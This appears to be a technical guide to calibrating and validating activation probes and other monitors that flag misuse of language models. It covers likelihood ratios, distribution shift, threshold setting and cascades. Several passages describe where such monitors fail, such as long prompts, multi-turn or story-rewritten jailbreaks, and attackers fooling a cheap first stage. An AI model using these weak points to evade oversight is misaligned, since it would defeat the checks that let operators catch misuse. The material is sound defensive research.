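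He is right, and his objection applies equally to a probe calibrated and validated on misuse requests written by the developer's own staff. But the objection has limits, most of which he acknowledges. It does not apply to uncalibrated systems, to research and development, or to choosing between systems. Overfitting also decreases as datasets grow, and probe developers can often collect many thousands of harmless cases, though seldom as many cases of misuse.

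Some of what Morrison calls sampling variability is also a real error in the reported LRs. If the calibration sample happened to contain unusually low harmless scores, the fitted rule will overstate the evidence in every later case. A flexible method such as PAV can also reveal that a straight line was the wrong shape, which refitting a straight line cannot do. In Morrison's simulation with skewed scores, the LRs were less accurate, but recalibrating them with the same type of model showed little sign of this.

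A developer can allow for the overfitting by simulating many perfectly calibrated datasets with the same numbers of cases as the real one and a similar Cllr. If 95% of them have a devPAV below 0.15, a measured value of 0.12 is within the range expected of calibrated data, but a value of 0.6 is cause for concern.

### No standard for a good Cllr

van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated LR systems, hoping to establish what counts as a good Cllr. They found that 80 of the publications reported Cllr, and that 45 of those also reported Cllr-min. None of the publications on DNA analysis reported it, perhaps because DNA evidence is often so strong that Cllr would be close to zero.

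The Cllr values showed no clear pattern. Systems for comparing materials such as glass and paint mostly had values below 0.4, while systems for comparing signatures typically had values around 0.6. But the values depended heavily on the test data. One publication on face comparison reported 0.12 on a 2011 proficiency test and 1.66 on the 2020 test. The reviewers recommend that researchers compare systems on shared public datasets.

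A single Cllr figure means little because it depends on which harmless cases are used. The invented probe's Cllr is 0.24 against harmless traffic in general but 0.51 against legitimate security work, even when the LRs are correct for each comparison. A developer could halve the published Cllr by choosing easier harmless cases.

Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logical pass mark for Cllr is 1, provided that the system is calibrated. They point out that rejecting evidence because it is weak would be a mistake, since several weak pieces can be strong together. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether an LR is informative, but a probe with a Cllr of 0.95 probably isn't worth a reviewer's time.

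### A test protocol for a probe

Forensic scientists have already published tools for most of this work. *From data to a validated score-based LR system* (Leegwater, Vergeer and colleagues, 2024) provides a guide with a worked notebook, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's open-source software draws the plots and calculates Cllr and devPAV.

**Data.** The rules for choosing calibration cases, and for keeping related cases in the same set, also apply to validation cases. Morrison and colleagues stress that whether the data are suitable is a matter of judgement, so the developer should describe the data and explain the decision.

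**The number of cases** needed depends on the largest LR the developer wants to report. Suppose the developer of the invented probe caps LRs at 300. Only about 1 in 1,150 harmless conversations has an LR between 100 and 300, so a validation set with 1,000 harmless conversations would probably contain one or none. A set with 20,000 harmless and 300 misuse conversations would have about 17 harmless and 43 misuse conversations in that range, enough to estimate the discrepancy to within a factor of about 1.8 with 95% confidence. Finding 300 real cases of misuse would take about 3 million conversations at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A developer with fewer cases should lower the cap.

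A Tippett plot shows the full range of LRs and any general shift. A PAV plot, which shows recalibrated LRs against reported LRs, makes other errors easier to see. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute, points below the diagonal are LRs that were too high, and a line flatter than the diagonal means the LRs are too extreme. The Hannig and Iyer plot shows the size of the error in each range of LRs, with its uncertainty.

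The developer should repeat the test on important groups of harmless users, with enough cases from each. The invented probe's general LRs have a Cllr of 0.68 when applied to security work alone. That is below 1, even though these LRs greatly overstate the evidence against security professionals.

The developer should decide before the test how much overstatement is acceptable, because a test with a very large validation set will detect errors too small to matter. A test with a small set may miss large errors, so a confidence band that includes zero is not enough for a pass. It is reasonable to report LRs in a range only if the band excludes overstatement by more than a factor of 3. With the numbers of cases above, a correctly calibrated probe would meet this rule for LRs between 100 and 300 about 19 times in 20.

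| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The validation cases do not resemble the traffic. | Report no LR. |
| Cllr is 1 or more, or the plots show a clear bias. | Report no LR until the probe has been recalibrated and has passed on new cases. |
| The band for a high range allows overstatement by more than a factor of 3. | Cap LRs at the top of the highest range that passes. |
| The band for a middle or low range allows it. | Report no LR until recalibration. |
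| A subgroup fails. | Give that group its own table of LRs, or report none for it. |
| One conversation has an LR far above any in the validation set. | Report the cap, and check for an error or an unusual kind of input. |

The first two rules follow the voice-comparison consensus, under which experts should end their evaluation if they have no suitable validation data or if the results are not well calibrated. A developer who changes the calibration rule after a failed test needs new validation cases, because the old ones influenced the new rule.

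A probe that fails a calibration test can still be useful for ranking conversations. *Why calibrating LR-systems is best practice* (2020) examined a published forensic system and found its outputs too badly calibrated to count as likelihood ratios, but still usable as scores. A probe's developer can likewise use the scores to decide which conversations reviewers read first, without stating the strength of the evidence in the report.

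## Whether calibration survives real traffic

A validation test shows that likelihood ratios (LRs) are calibrated for conversations like those in the validation set. Customers may then send longer documents, write in other languages, or use a feature that did not exist when the developer collected the data. Such a difference between the calibration data and real traffic is a distribution shift. Several studies from 2026 measured its effect on probes and repeatedly found false positive rates (FPRs) two to five times the intended rate.

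### A small shift in the running example

Harmless conversations in the example have an average score of 0. Suppose the product attracts new customers and this average rises to 0.5, while the standard deviation stays at 1 and misuse scores stay the same. The threshold of 2.33 is then 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless average. The FPR rises from 1% to about 3.4%, so a million harmless conversations produce about 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

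The correct LRs also change. For the new pair of curves, ln LR = 2.5s − 4.375, where s is the score, but the developer's table still uses ln LR = 3s − 4.5.

| Evidence | LR in the developer's table | Correct LR after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm | 75 | 22 |
| A score of 2.8 | 49 | 14 |
| A score of 3 | 90 | 23 |
| A score of 4 | 1,808 | 277 |

The overstatement grows with the score, from a factor of 3.6 at a score of 2.8 to a factor of 6.5 at a score of 4. It is therefore largest for the conversations that reviewers are most likely to act on.

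### Drift and loss of ranking

Suppose instead that the shift adds 0.5 to every score, including those for misuse. The AUROC stays at 0.983. The FPR still rises to 3.4%, but raising the threshold by 0.5 restores both original error rates exactly. Recalibration fully repairs this kind of damage, which is drift of the operating point (the pair of error rates at a threshold).

When only the harmless scores rise, the two groups move closer together and the AUROC falls to 0.961. Raising the threshold to 2.83 brings the FPR back to 1%, but the true positive rate (TPR) falls from 75% to 57%. Recomputing the table of LRs would make it accurate again, but the probe would still separate misuse from harmless conversations less well than before, and only a better probe can fix that.

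*SpecGuard* (2026), a study of a detector for hidden triggers in language models, found mostly drift in the detector's normal range. The detector does not read activations, but its normal range, like a probe's, depends on the task, so a threshold suited to maths problems may be wrong for summaries. Even on summaries, the hardest task, its AUROC was 0.874. The researchers recommend calibrating on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each dataset.

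### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured that rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts that real people typed to chatbots.

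One detector is an ordinary linear probe. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, GradSafe compares gradients, and HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal. Windowed perplexity measures only how unusual the text is. The table gives the false positive rate on ToxicChat for four open models.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
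| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%. That could explain most of HiddenDetect's results but none of the linear probe's. MTK had a lower FPR when calibrated on 200 ToxicChat prompts, so the small calibration set was not the main problem.

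The source of the prompts mattered more. Of the 800 harmless prompts used to train the linear probe, 300 came from Dolly. The probe learned to give Dolly-like text low scores, so the threshold, which was calibrated on other Dolly prompts, was too low for text from other sources. A developer who takes harmless training and calibration prompts from one source can expect the same problem.

The researchers also set thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought the false positive rate close to 5%, but the linear probe then caught far fewer attacks.

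| Model | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

On Llama-2, a developer who trusted the nominal 5% false positive rate (FPR) would report a likelihood ratio (LR) of 19 for an alarm (0.954/0.05). On ToxicChat prompts, the FPR was actually 19.8%, so the correct LR was 4.8 (0.954/0.198). The new threshold cut the FPR to 4.0% and raised the LR to about 18. Recalibration made an alarm strong evidence again, but the detection rate fell below 95.4%, a level the probe had reached only with the extra false alarms.

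These detection rates are averages over twelve families of attack, and detection failed almost completely on some of them. One family adds a misleading suffix to the request. On Llama-2, the linear probe ranked these attacks fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.882, but detected only 0.2% of them at the new threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, but the name could mislead, because the threshold was already right for ToxicChat. About 4% of harmless prompts scored higher than almost all of these attacks, so lowering the threshold enough to catch more of them would exceed the limit on false alarms.

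### Shifts between and within benchmarks

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. Probes trained on the model they monitored flagged 27% of the safe prompts. Probes carried over from another model flagged 31%, so the transfer between models accounted for little of the increase over 5%. XSTest is deliberately difficult and is not a sample of traffic, so these figures are best read as false positive rates for users whose safe prompts sound dangerous.

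When the researchers set the threshold on a random half of the safe prompts and tested it on the other half, the FPR returned to about 5%. They point out that this would happen with any score, even a useless one, because both halves come from the same source. The informative figure is the share of unsafe requests caught at that threshold, which was 86.0% for probes trained on the monitored model, 81.1% for the best transferred probes, and only 50.7% for transferred probes fitted by logistic regression.

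Cases from a single benchmark can differ too. For the AgentDojo test, Gao used 100 harmless calibration cases to choose a threshold that should, with 95% confidence, keep the FPR below 10%. The calculation was sound, but it assumed that new cases would resemble the calibration cases. On 75 new cases built from different user tasks, the activation probe raised 14 false alarms (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. A monitor that combined activations with the visible text raised 15 false alarms (20.0%), as did one that used the text alone.

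### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues report the clearest loss of detection in their study of Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, which they made by placing a request among whole code repositories.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
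| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and MultiMax adds up the highest value from each of several detectors, called heads. Averaging across tokens diluted the attacks, while taking the maximum gave long harmless prompts many more chances to produce one high value.

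The averaging probe caught 86.3% of short attacks, so the absence of an alarm on a short prompt had an LR of about 0.14, which is useful evidence that the prompt was harmless. On a long prompt the LR was 1.00, so the absence of an alarm gave a reviewer no evidence that the prompt was harmless.

The ten-token window worked, and the researchers selected it for further use. Training on long prompts also worked but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither approach solved the other shifts. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, but 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The probe trained on long prompts missed 29.3% of the multi-turn attacks and 35.5% of the rewritten ones. Passing uncertain cases to a language model lowered the overall error further.

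Alpman and Altun found that probes lost ranking accuracy at much shorter lengths. On 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens, some with hidden instructions, probes trained on short text had an AUROC of 0.77 at best, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84. Alpman and Altun did not establish why the probes lost accuracy.

### New models and new languages

Updating the model can also cause a shift, because the probe's weights then apply to activations from a different network. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 comparisons between released versions of open models. They kept each probe and its 1% threshold fixed and ran the same prompts through both versions. The FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so nearly all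 of the change in FPR came from drift.

The largest rise came from replacing the Mistral-7B base model with its instruction-tuned version. The FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and the TPR from 39.6% to 79.1%, which reduced the LR of an alarm from about 39 to 5. A later update of the instruction-tuned model almost eliminated false alarms but also lowered the TPR from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator would receive fewer complaints and could easily mistake the update for an improvement.

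*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports more loss of ranking than Shire and Kim found. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of the cases tested, while quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, rarely did. The worst losses occurred in particular combinations of monitor and layer. Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons used each probe's best layer, which may be why they found so little loss.

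A change of language can harm both a probe's calibration and its ranking of problems. Paganelli and colleagues found that probes trained on English to predict a model's success lost calibration in other languages. They then used the predictions to choose between eight models for each maths problem, balancing likely success against cost. Rescaling the English-trained probes' predictions closed only 26% of the gap to probes trained on all ten languages, partly because the multilingual probes also ranked problems better.

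### Keeping a calibration current

Forensic scientists face the same difficulty with each new case because recordings differ in noise, speaking style and the population of possible speakers. *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems* therefore sets out a rule that laboratories must test their systems under realistic case conditions. Morrison and colleagues trace such calls back to the 1960s. An examiner can choose suitable data after hearing the recordings in a case, but a probe's developer has to choose before the traffic arrives and then apply the same LRs to millions of conversations. One validation therefore cannot satisfy the rule for long.

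#### Representative data and subgroups

The harmless calibration cases should be a recent random sample of the product's traffic. In the running example, 10,000 conversations would contain about one case of misuse and 100 false alarms, so treating the whole sample as harmless would barely affect the FPR. The developer should still label the highest-scoring conversations, because a single case of misuse matters more among them. Deleting every flagged conversation would be a mistake, because it would remove the false alarms the developer is trying to count.

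Subgroup figures help because the mix of users can change even when each group's scores do not. If legitimate security work grew from 1% to 20% of harmless conversations, the overall FPR in the example would rise from 1% to about 2.6%. A developer with separate figures for each group would need only the new proportions to calculate the new rate.

False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task, which an overall rate doesn't show. In Gao's test at the 5% limit, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. Its FPR was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. Two alarms are too few to estimate a rate. Setting a threshold for a subgroup with Gao's method would also take at least 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit and, by the same formula, 299 for a 1% limit.

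#### Monitoring the alarm rate

When misuse is rare, the share of all conversations that raise an alarm almost equals the FPR, so an operator can track the FPR without labels. The invented probe should raise about 10 alarms per 1,000 conversations. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about 1 in 300 samples of that size, whereas the shift to a mean of 0.5 would produce about 34. More misuse could also raise the count, but it would have to grow from 0.01% to about 3% of traffic to have the same effect. An operator could soon tell which had happened by reading a random sample of the alarms.

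Missing more misuse barely changes the alarm rate. If the average misuse score fell from 3 to 1, the probe would catch 9 of every 100 cases instead of 75, but total alarms per million conversations would fall only from 10,074 to about 10,008. Pooled calibration error has the same weakness. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested text-based prompt-injection detectors and found one with a calibration error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone, which harmless cases outnumbered by 13 to 1. Detecting such failures requires a steady supply of newly confirmed misuse. People and models may also adapt to a monitor, which undermines any ratio measured on cases where nobody was trying to evade it.

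#### Checking a new model before release

Before releasing a new model, a developer can run stored harmless prompts through it. Shire and Kim calculated the mean and standard deviation of the probe scores before and after each update, then used a normal curve to estimate the FPR at the old threshold. Their check gave a warning if the estimate had at least doubled or halved. Across many layers, it flagged 91.8% of the cases where the actual FPR had changed that much, while a rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of them. Their check correctly gave no warning in 89.8% of the other cases. Counting the stored prompts that scored above the threshold worked about as well as the normal-curve estimate. Either method can detect changes in the model but not in what customers send.

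Re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the average FPR to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where it was tried. Correcting the LRs takes more work, because the developer also needs scores for misuse. If H1 describes the user's request, the old labels remain valid, so the developer can run the same conversations through the new model. But the labels may be out of date if H1 describes the model's behaviour. Alpman and Altun found that the prompts on which models changed their answers to please the user often differed from one model to another, so a label based on one model's behaviour was often wrong for another.

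#### Triggers and an expiry date

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model weights, system prompt or chat format | Re-score the stored cases, then refit and retest the LRs. |
| A new product, language or large group of customers | Label a sample from the new group and test its LRs separately. |
| Inputs longer than any in the validation set | Check the ranking first, and change or retrain the probe if it has failed. |
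| An alarm rate more than double or less than half the expected rate | Review a random sample of conversations, including alarms, to find the cause. |
| A newly discovered kind of misuse | Score examples and check how many the probe misses. |
| The expiry date | Repeat the validation on recent traffic. |

An expiry date guards against gradual changes that don't set off the other triggers. These studies compared fixed datasets and did not follow one product's traffic over time, so they do not show how long a calibration lasts. Three months is a cautious starting point, and a developer can extend it if repeated validations give similar results. Once a calibration expires, the monitoring system should stop showing LRs until they pass validation again.

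## Setting thresholds for automated action

A monitoring system that acts automatically has to turn each score into a decision, usually by comparing it with a threshold. To set that threshold, the operator needs the prior odds and a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be, in addition to the likelihood ratio (LR).

### The cost-based rule

Suppose the system can either block a reply or let it through. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm (blocking a harmless conversation) and C_miss the cost of a miss (letting misuse through). Once the score is known, the expected costs are:

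- for blocking, P(H2 | score) × C_FA
- for letting the reply through, P(H1 | score) × C_miss

Blocking is cheaper when the posterior odds of misuse exceed C_FA / C_miss. Posterior odds are the prior odds times the LR, so dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule:

act when LR > (C_FA / C_miss) × prior odds against H1

In the running example, the prior odds against misuse are 9,999 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 10 to justify automated action, which corresponds to a score of about 2.27.

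*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which covers alerts in security operations centres, gives the same rule for probabilities: act when the calibrated probability exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss). Here that is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if a false alarm and a miss were equally bad. The paper also recommends escalating uncertain alerts that fall just below the threshold. If the stated values of C_FA and C_miss are right, this implicitly lowers the threshold.

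A conversation exactly at the threshold has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being misuse, but among all conversations above the threshold, about 1 in 153 is misuse. The rule also depends on calibration. If every reported LR were ten times too large, the system would start blocking at a true LR of 1 and block 6.7% of harmless conversations instead of 1.2%.

Every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately. The original threshold of 2.33 corresponds to an LR of 12, so at this base rate it is right only if a miss is about 830 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who finds that ratio unreasonable should change the threshold.

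### Base rates and actions

With the costs fixed, a tenfold fall in the base rate raises the required LR tenfold and the threshold by 0.77.

| Base rate of misuse | LR must exceed | Score threshold | Harmless conversations blocked | Misuse blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 23% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 49% |

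In the top row, the system blocks some conversations whose scores are evidence against misuse, because misuse is common and each missed case does so much harm. Operators often know the base rate only to within a factor of ten, so the threshold is quite uncertain too.

Different actions need different thresholds because some do more harm than others when taken by mistake. The examples below use invented harm ratios and a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

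| Action | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | LR must exceed | Score threshold | Harmless conversations affected per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 232,000 |
| Escalate to a second check | 10,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 66,800 |
| Block the reply | 1,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 11,700 |
| Suspend the account | 1 | 10,000 | 4.57 | 2 |

The last row would be unsafe in practice. If a developer's data support LRs only up to 300, no score justifies suspension, because an LR of 300 gives about a 3% probability of misuse. The system could still pass the account to a person who can look for other evidence.

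### Where the costs come from

For their Gemini probe, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts and a weight of 5 to the share of attacks missed. Minimising the weighted sum is equivalent to acting when the likelihood ratio exceeds 50/5, or 10. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, these weights imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

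Misses initially had a weight of 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 50, but this let too many attacks through. The later weights reduced the share of short attacks that the selected probe missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised the share of ordinary coding prompts it flagged from 0.21% to 0.7%.

The harm assigned to a miss should include only harm that the action would have prevented. *RESCUE* (2026) shows why this matters with monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems to be failing. In one setting the monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but on average only after 133 steps. Resetting would have been a net benefit only with a false-positive rate below 1.01%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. In another setting the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%, so resetting was a net loss in both.

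People who set thresholds by intuition may misjudge the balance between false alarms and misses. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people the chance to pay $5 to avoid a possible loss of $20, and asked how much they would pay for a warning signal with known error rates. Average offers were close to what the signals were worth. But when the probability of a loss was 10% or 20%, participants overpaid by about 60 cents for signals that gave false alarms but no misses. When the loss was more likely, their offers did not fall enough as the cost of misses rose.

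The researchers think many participants did not distinguish between the two errors. In another task, some signals raised false alarms but never missed, so their all-clears were always right. Yet 28% of participants paid for protection after such an all-clear, compared with 5% when the signal was perfect. Misuse is far rarer than any loss in this experiment, so someone choosing a threshold by intuition could well accept too many false alarms. Frequent false alarms can eventually cause misses too. Ugarov and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the general alarm was off before the fatal 2010 blowout because false alarms would have woken people at night.

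### False-alarm budgets

Operators who can't agree on how harmful each type of error is, or don't know the base rate, can instead set a maximum acceptable false positive rate (FPR), α, and catch as much misuse as possible within it. Gao writes this as maximising the true positive rate (TPR) subject to FPR ≤ α. Setting the threshold then requires only harmless cases, which are usually plentiful, but the threshold doesn't change when misuse becomes more common or more dangerous.

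A smaller false-positive budget still means more missed positives. In the running example, cutting the budget from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 and lowers the TPR from 75% to 46%.

The simplest way to meet a 5% budget with 100 harmless calibration cases is to use the fifth-highest score as the threshold, so that four of the 100 lie above it. But a different sample would give a different threshold, and there is a 44% chance that the true FPR exceeds 5%. Gao's method allows for this:

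1. Take the highest score in each of m independent harmless units, and sort these scores from highest to lowest.
2. For each rank r, find the 95th percentile of the Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. With 95% confidence, the share of new harmless units scoring above the r-th highest score is no greater than this.
3. Choose the largest r for which that limit is within the budget, and raise an alarm only when a score is strictly higher than the r-th.

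With 100 cases and a 5% budget, the method sets the threshold at the second-highest score, for which the limit is 4.7%. The calculation doesn't assume any particular score distribution, but the guarantee fails if traffic differs from the calibration cases. It also covers only the overall rate, not the rate for each group of users.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares this kind of guarantee with a weaker one, conformal risk control, which keeps the FPR within budget on average over possible calibration sets. With 100 cases, the weaker guarantee permits using the fifth-highest score as the threshold. That may be acceptable to an operator who recalibrates often, but one who sets a threshold once and relies on it for months should prefer the stronger guarantee, even though it misses more misuse.

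#### When to abstain

The strictest threshold the method can choose is the highest calibration score. The true FPR at that threshold exceeds 5% only if all m harmless scores happened to fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the minimum for 95% confidence. In general,

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

The minimum is 29 cases for a 10% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget.

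The system should abstain from automated action when there are too few harmless cases for any threshold taken from the data to meet the stated guarantee. Gao's browser-agent test had 23 independent harmless cases. Setting the threshold at the highest of their scores would have left a 31% chance that the true false positive rate was above 5%, so the monitor abstained at both the 5% and 10% budgets.

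An abstaining monitor raises no false alarms, but reporting its false positive rate as zero would be misleading because it also catches nothing. The operator should record that the automated check is off, and send cases to a slower check or a person while collecting more data.

### Detection rates within a budget

Gao's results show how much a monitor can miss at a low false positive rate even when it ranks cases well. The table compares monitors that used the information visible at the time, the model's activations, or both.

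| Test | Monitor | AUROC | Detected at 5% budget | Detected at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Visible information | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals (LASR) | Visible information | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Refusals (LASR) | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% |
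| Refusals (LASR) | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions (AgentDojo) | Activations, averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |

Adding activations to the visible information raised AUROC on high-stakes inputs by less than 0.02, but it raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points. Someone comparing the monitors by AUROC would probably have thought activations hardly worth adding.

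The detection rates are low partly because the thresholds were set cautiously. With only 69 harmless calibration cases for high-stakes inputs, the 5% budget required using the highest calibration score as the threshold. The combined monitor's actual FPR was 0.7%, so its alarms had an LR of about 97. More calibration cases would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. LASR had 372 harmless calibration cases, and the main problem there at the 5% budget was that many refusals scored no higher than harmless cases.

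The AgentDojo result is worse, but its AUROC of 0.922 and its detection count aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC measures the ranking of single attempts and each case in the count covers ten attempts. With 38 cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Training for a high AUROC can make a monitor less useful. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where the FPR was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% FPR limit it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for a 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

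### Cascades

A system with a second, more accurate check can use two thresholds. It lets a conversation through if the probe score is below the lower threshold, acts if the score is above the upper one, and sends everything in between to the second check.

The cost rule gives both thresholds. In the running example, suppose the second check is a tenth as bad as a wrongful block and is always correct. Checking is better than letting the conversation through when the probability of misuse is above 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to an LR of 1 and a score of 1.5. Blocking without a check is better only when the probability is above 90%, which requires an LR of about 90,000 and a score of 5.3.

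About 6.7% of harmless conversations and 92% of misuse score between the two thresholds. A less accurate check would narrow that gap. But when misuse is this rare, a probe score will almost never be strong enough evidence to block a reply by itself.

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The 8% share is hard to reconcile with that cost, since sending 8% of cases to Flash should cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless those cases are unusually short. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which is closer to the reported cost. The confidence intervals for the errors overlap, so the saving is better established than the reduction in error.

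Combining the probe with Flash can help because they make different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, but Flash missed far fewer of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The error rose again when more cases were sent to Flash than in the best cascade.

Cunningham and colleagues found in their study of re-used representations that a low-compute first stage could cut a strong classifier's compute use more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Some two-stage systems slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone, apparently because the first stage removed more of the strong classifier's false alarms than its correct ones. The researchers warn that this may not hold against attackers, who can keep a request from reaching the stronger stage by fooling only the weaker one.

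In the newer Anthropic system, Cunningham and colleagues could set a low threshold for the probe because crossing it led to another check instead of a refusal. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The system added about one-fortieth as much computation as their earlier single classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1%.

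The final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the second, external classifier. Averaging makes sense because the probe's errors correlated less with the external classifier's errors than two external classifiers' errors did with each other.

### Review budgets

When people do the second check, the limit is often the number of cases they can read. In that case, the operator can skip the threshold and send them the highest-scoring cases until their time runs out. This works even with an uncalibrated probe.

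Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested such a policy on wrong answers to maths problems. Three open models each solved problems from two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, then judged whether their own answers were correct. The researchers ranked the answers either by the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes" or by the score of a probe trained on its activations as it judged. They counted how many errors were among the 5% of answers ranked most doubtful. The fourth column below gives the most errors that any method could find by selecting 5% of the answers.

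| Model | Dataset | Answers that were wrong | Most errors a 5% review could find | Found by the probe | Found by the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 6% | 82% | 49% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 8% | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 18% | 28% | 23% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 18% | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 27% | 19% | 17% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 49% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

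The probe found 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors, with a median of 7.4. It found only 10% of Llama's errors on MATH, but this was close to the most the review budget allowed, because nearly every answer it selected was wrong. A report of errors found within a review budget should therefore also give the share of cases that contain errors.

For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe found more errors than the verdict at a 5% review budget, even though the verdict had a slightly higher AUROC (0.873 against 0.858). Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the average share of errors found across all review budgets from 0 to 100%. Performance at 5% therefore barely affects it.

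They also show how to calculate the share of unreviewed answers that are wrong:

remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − share of errors found) / (1 − share reviewed)

For Gemma on GSM8K, the probe reduces it from 6.1% to 3.3% (0.061 × 0.513 / 0.95). Ranking by the model's verdict reduces it to 4.7%.

In the running example, a team that can read 1,000 conversations per million would find about 46 of the 100 cases of misuse. A fixed quota keeps the workload predictable, but reviewers will read 1,000 conversations even when there is no misuse. They will also read only 1,000 during an attack, when the cost-based rule would have them read more.

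### What a hard threshold discards

With a threshold of 2.33, a score of 2.34 raises an alarm and a score of 2.32 does not, although their LRs are 12.4 and 11.7. A score of 4 raises the same alarm as a score of 2.34. If the invented probe reported only whether it had raised an alarm, its Cllr, which is 0 for perfect evidence and 1 for useless evidence, would rise from 0.24 to 0.49, even with the correct LR for each outcome.

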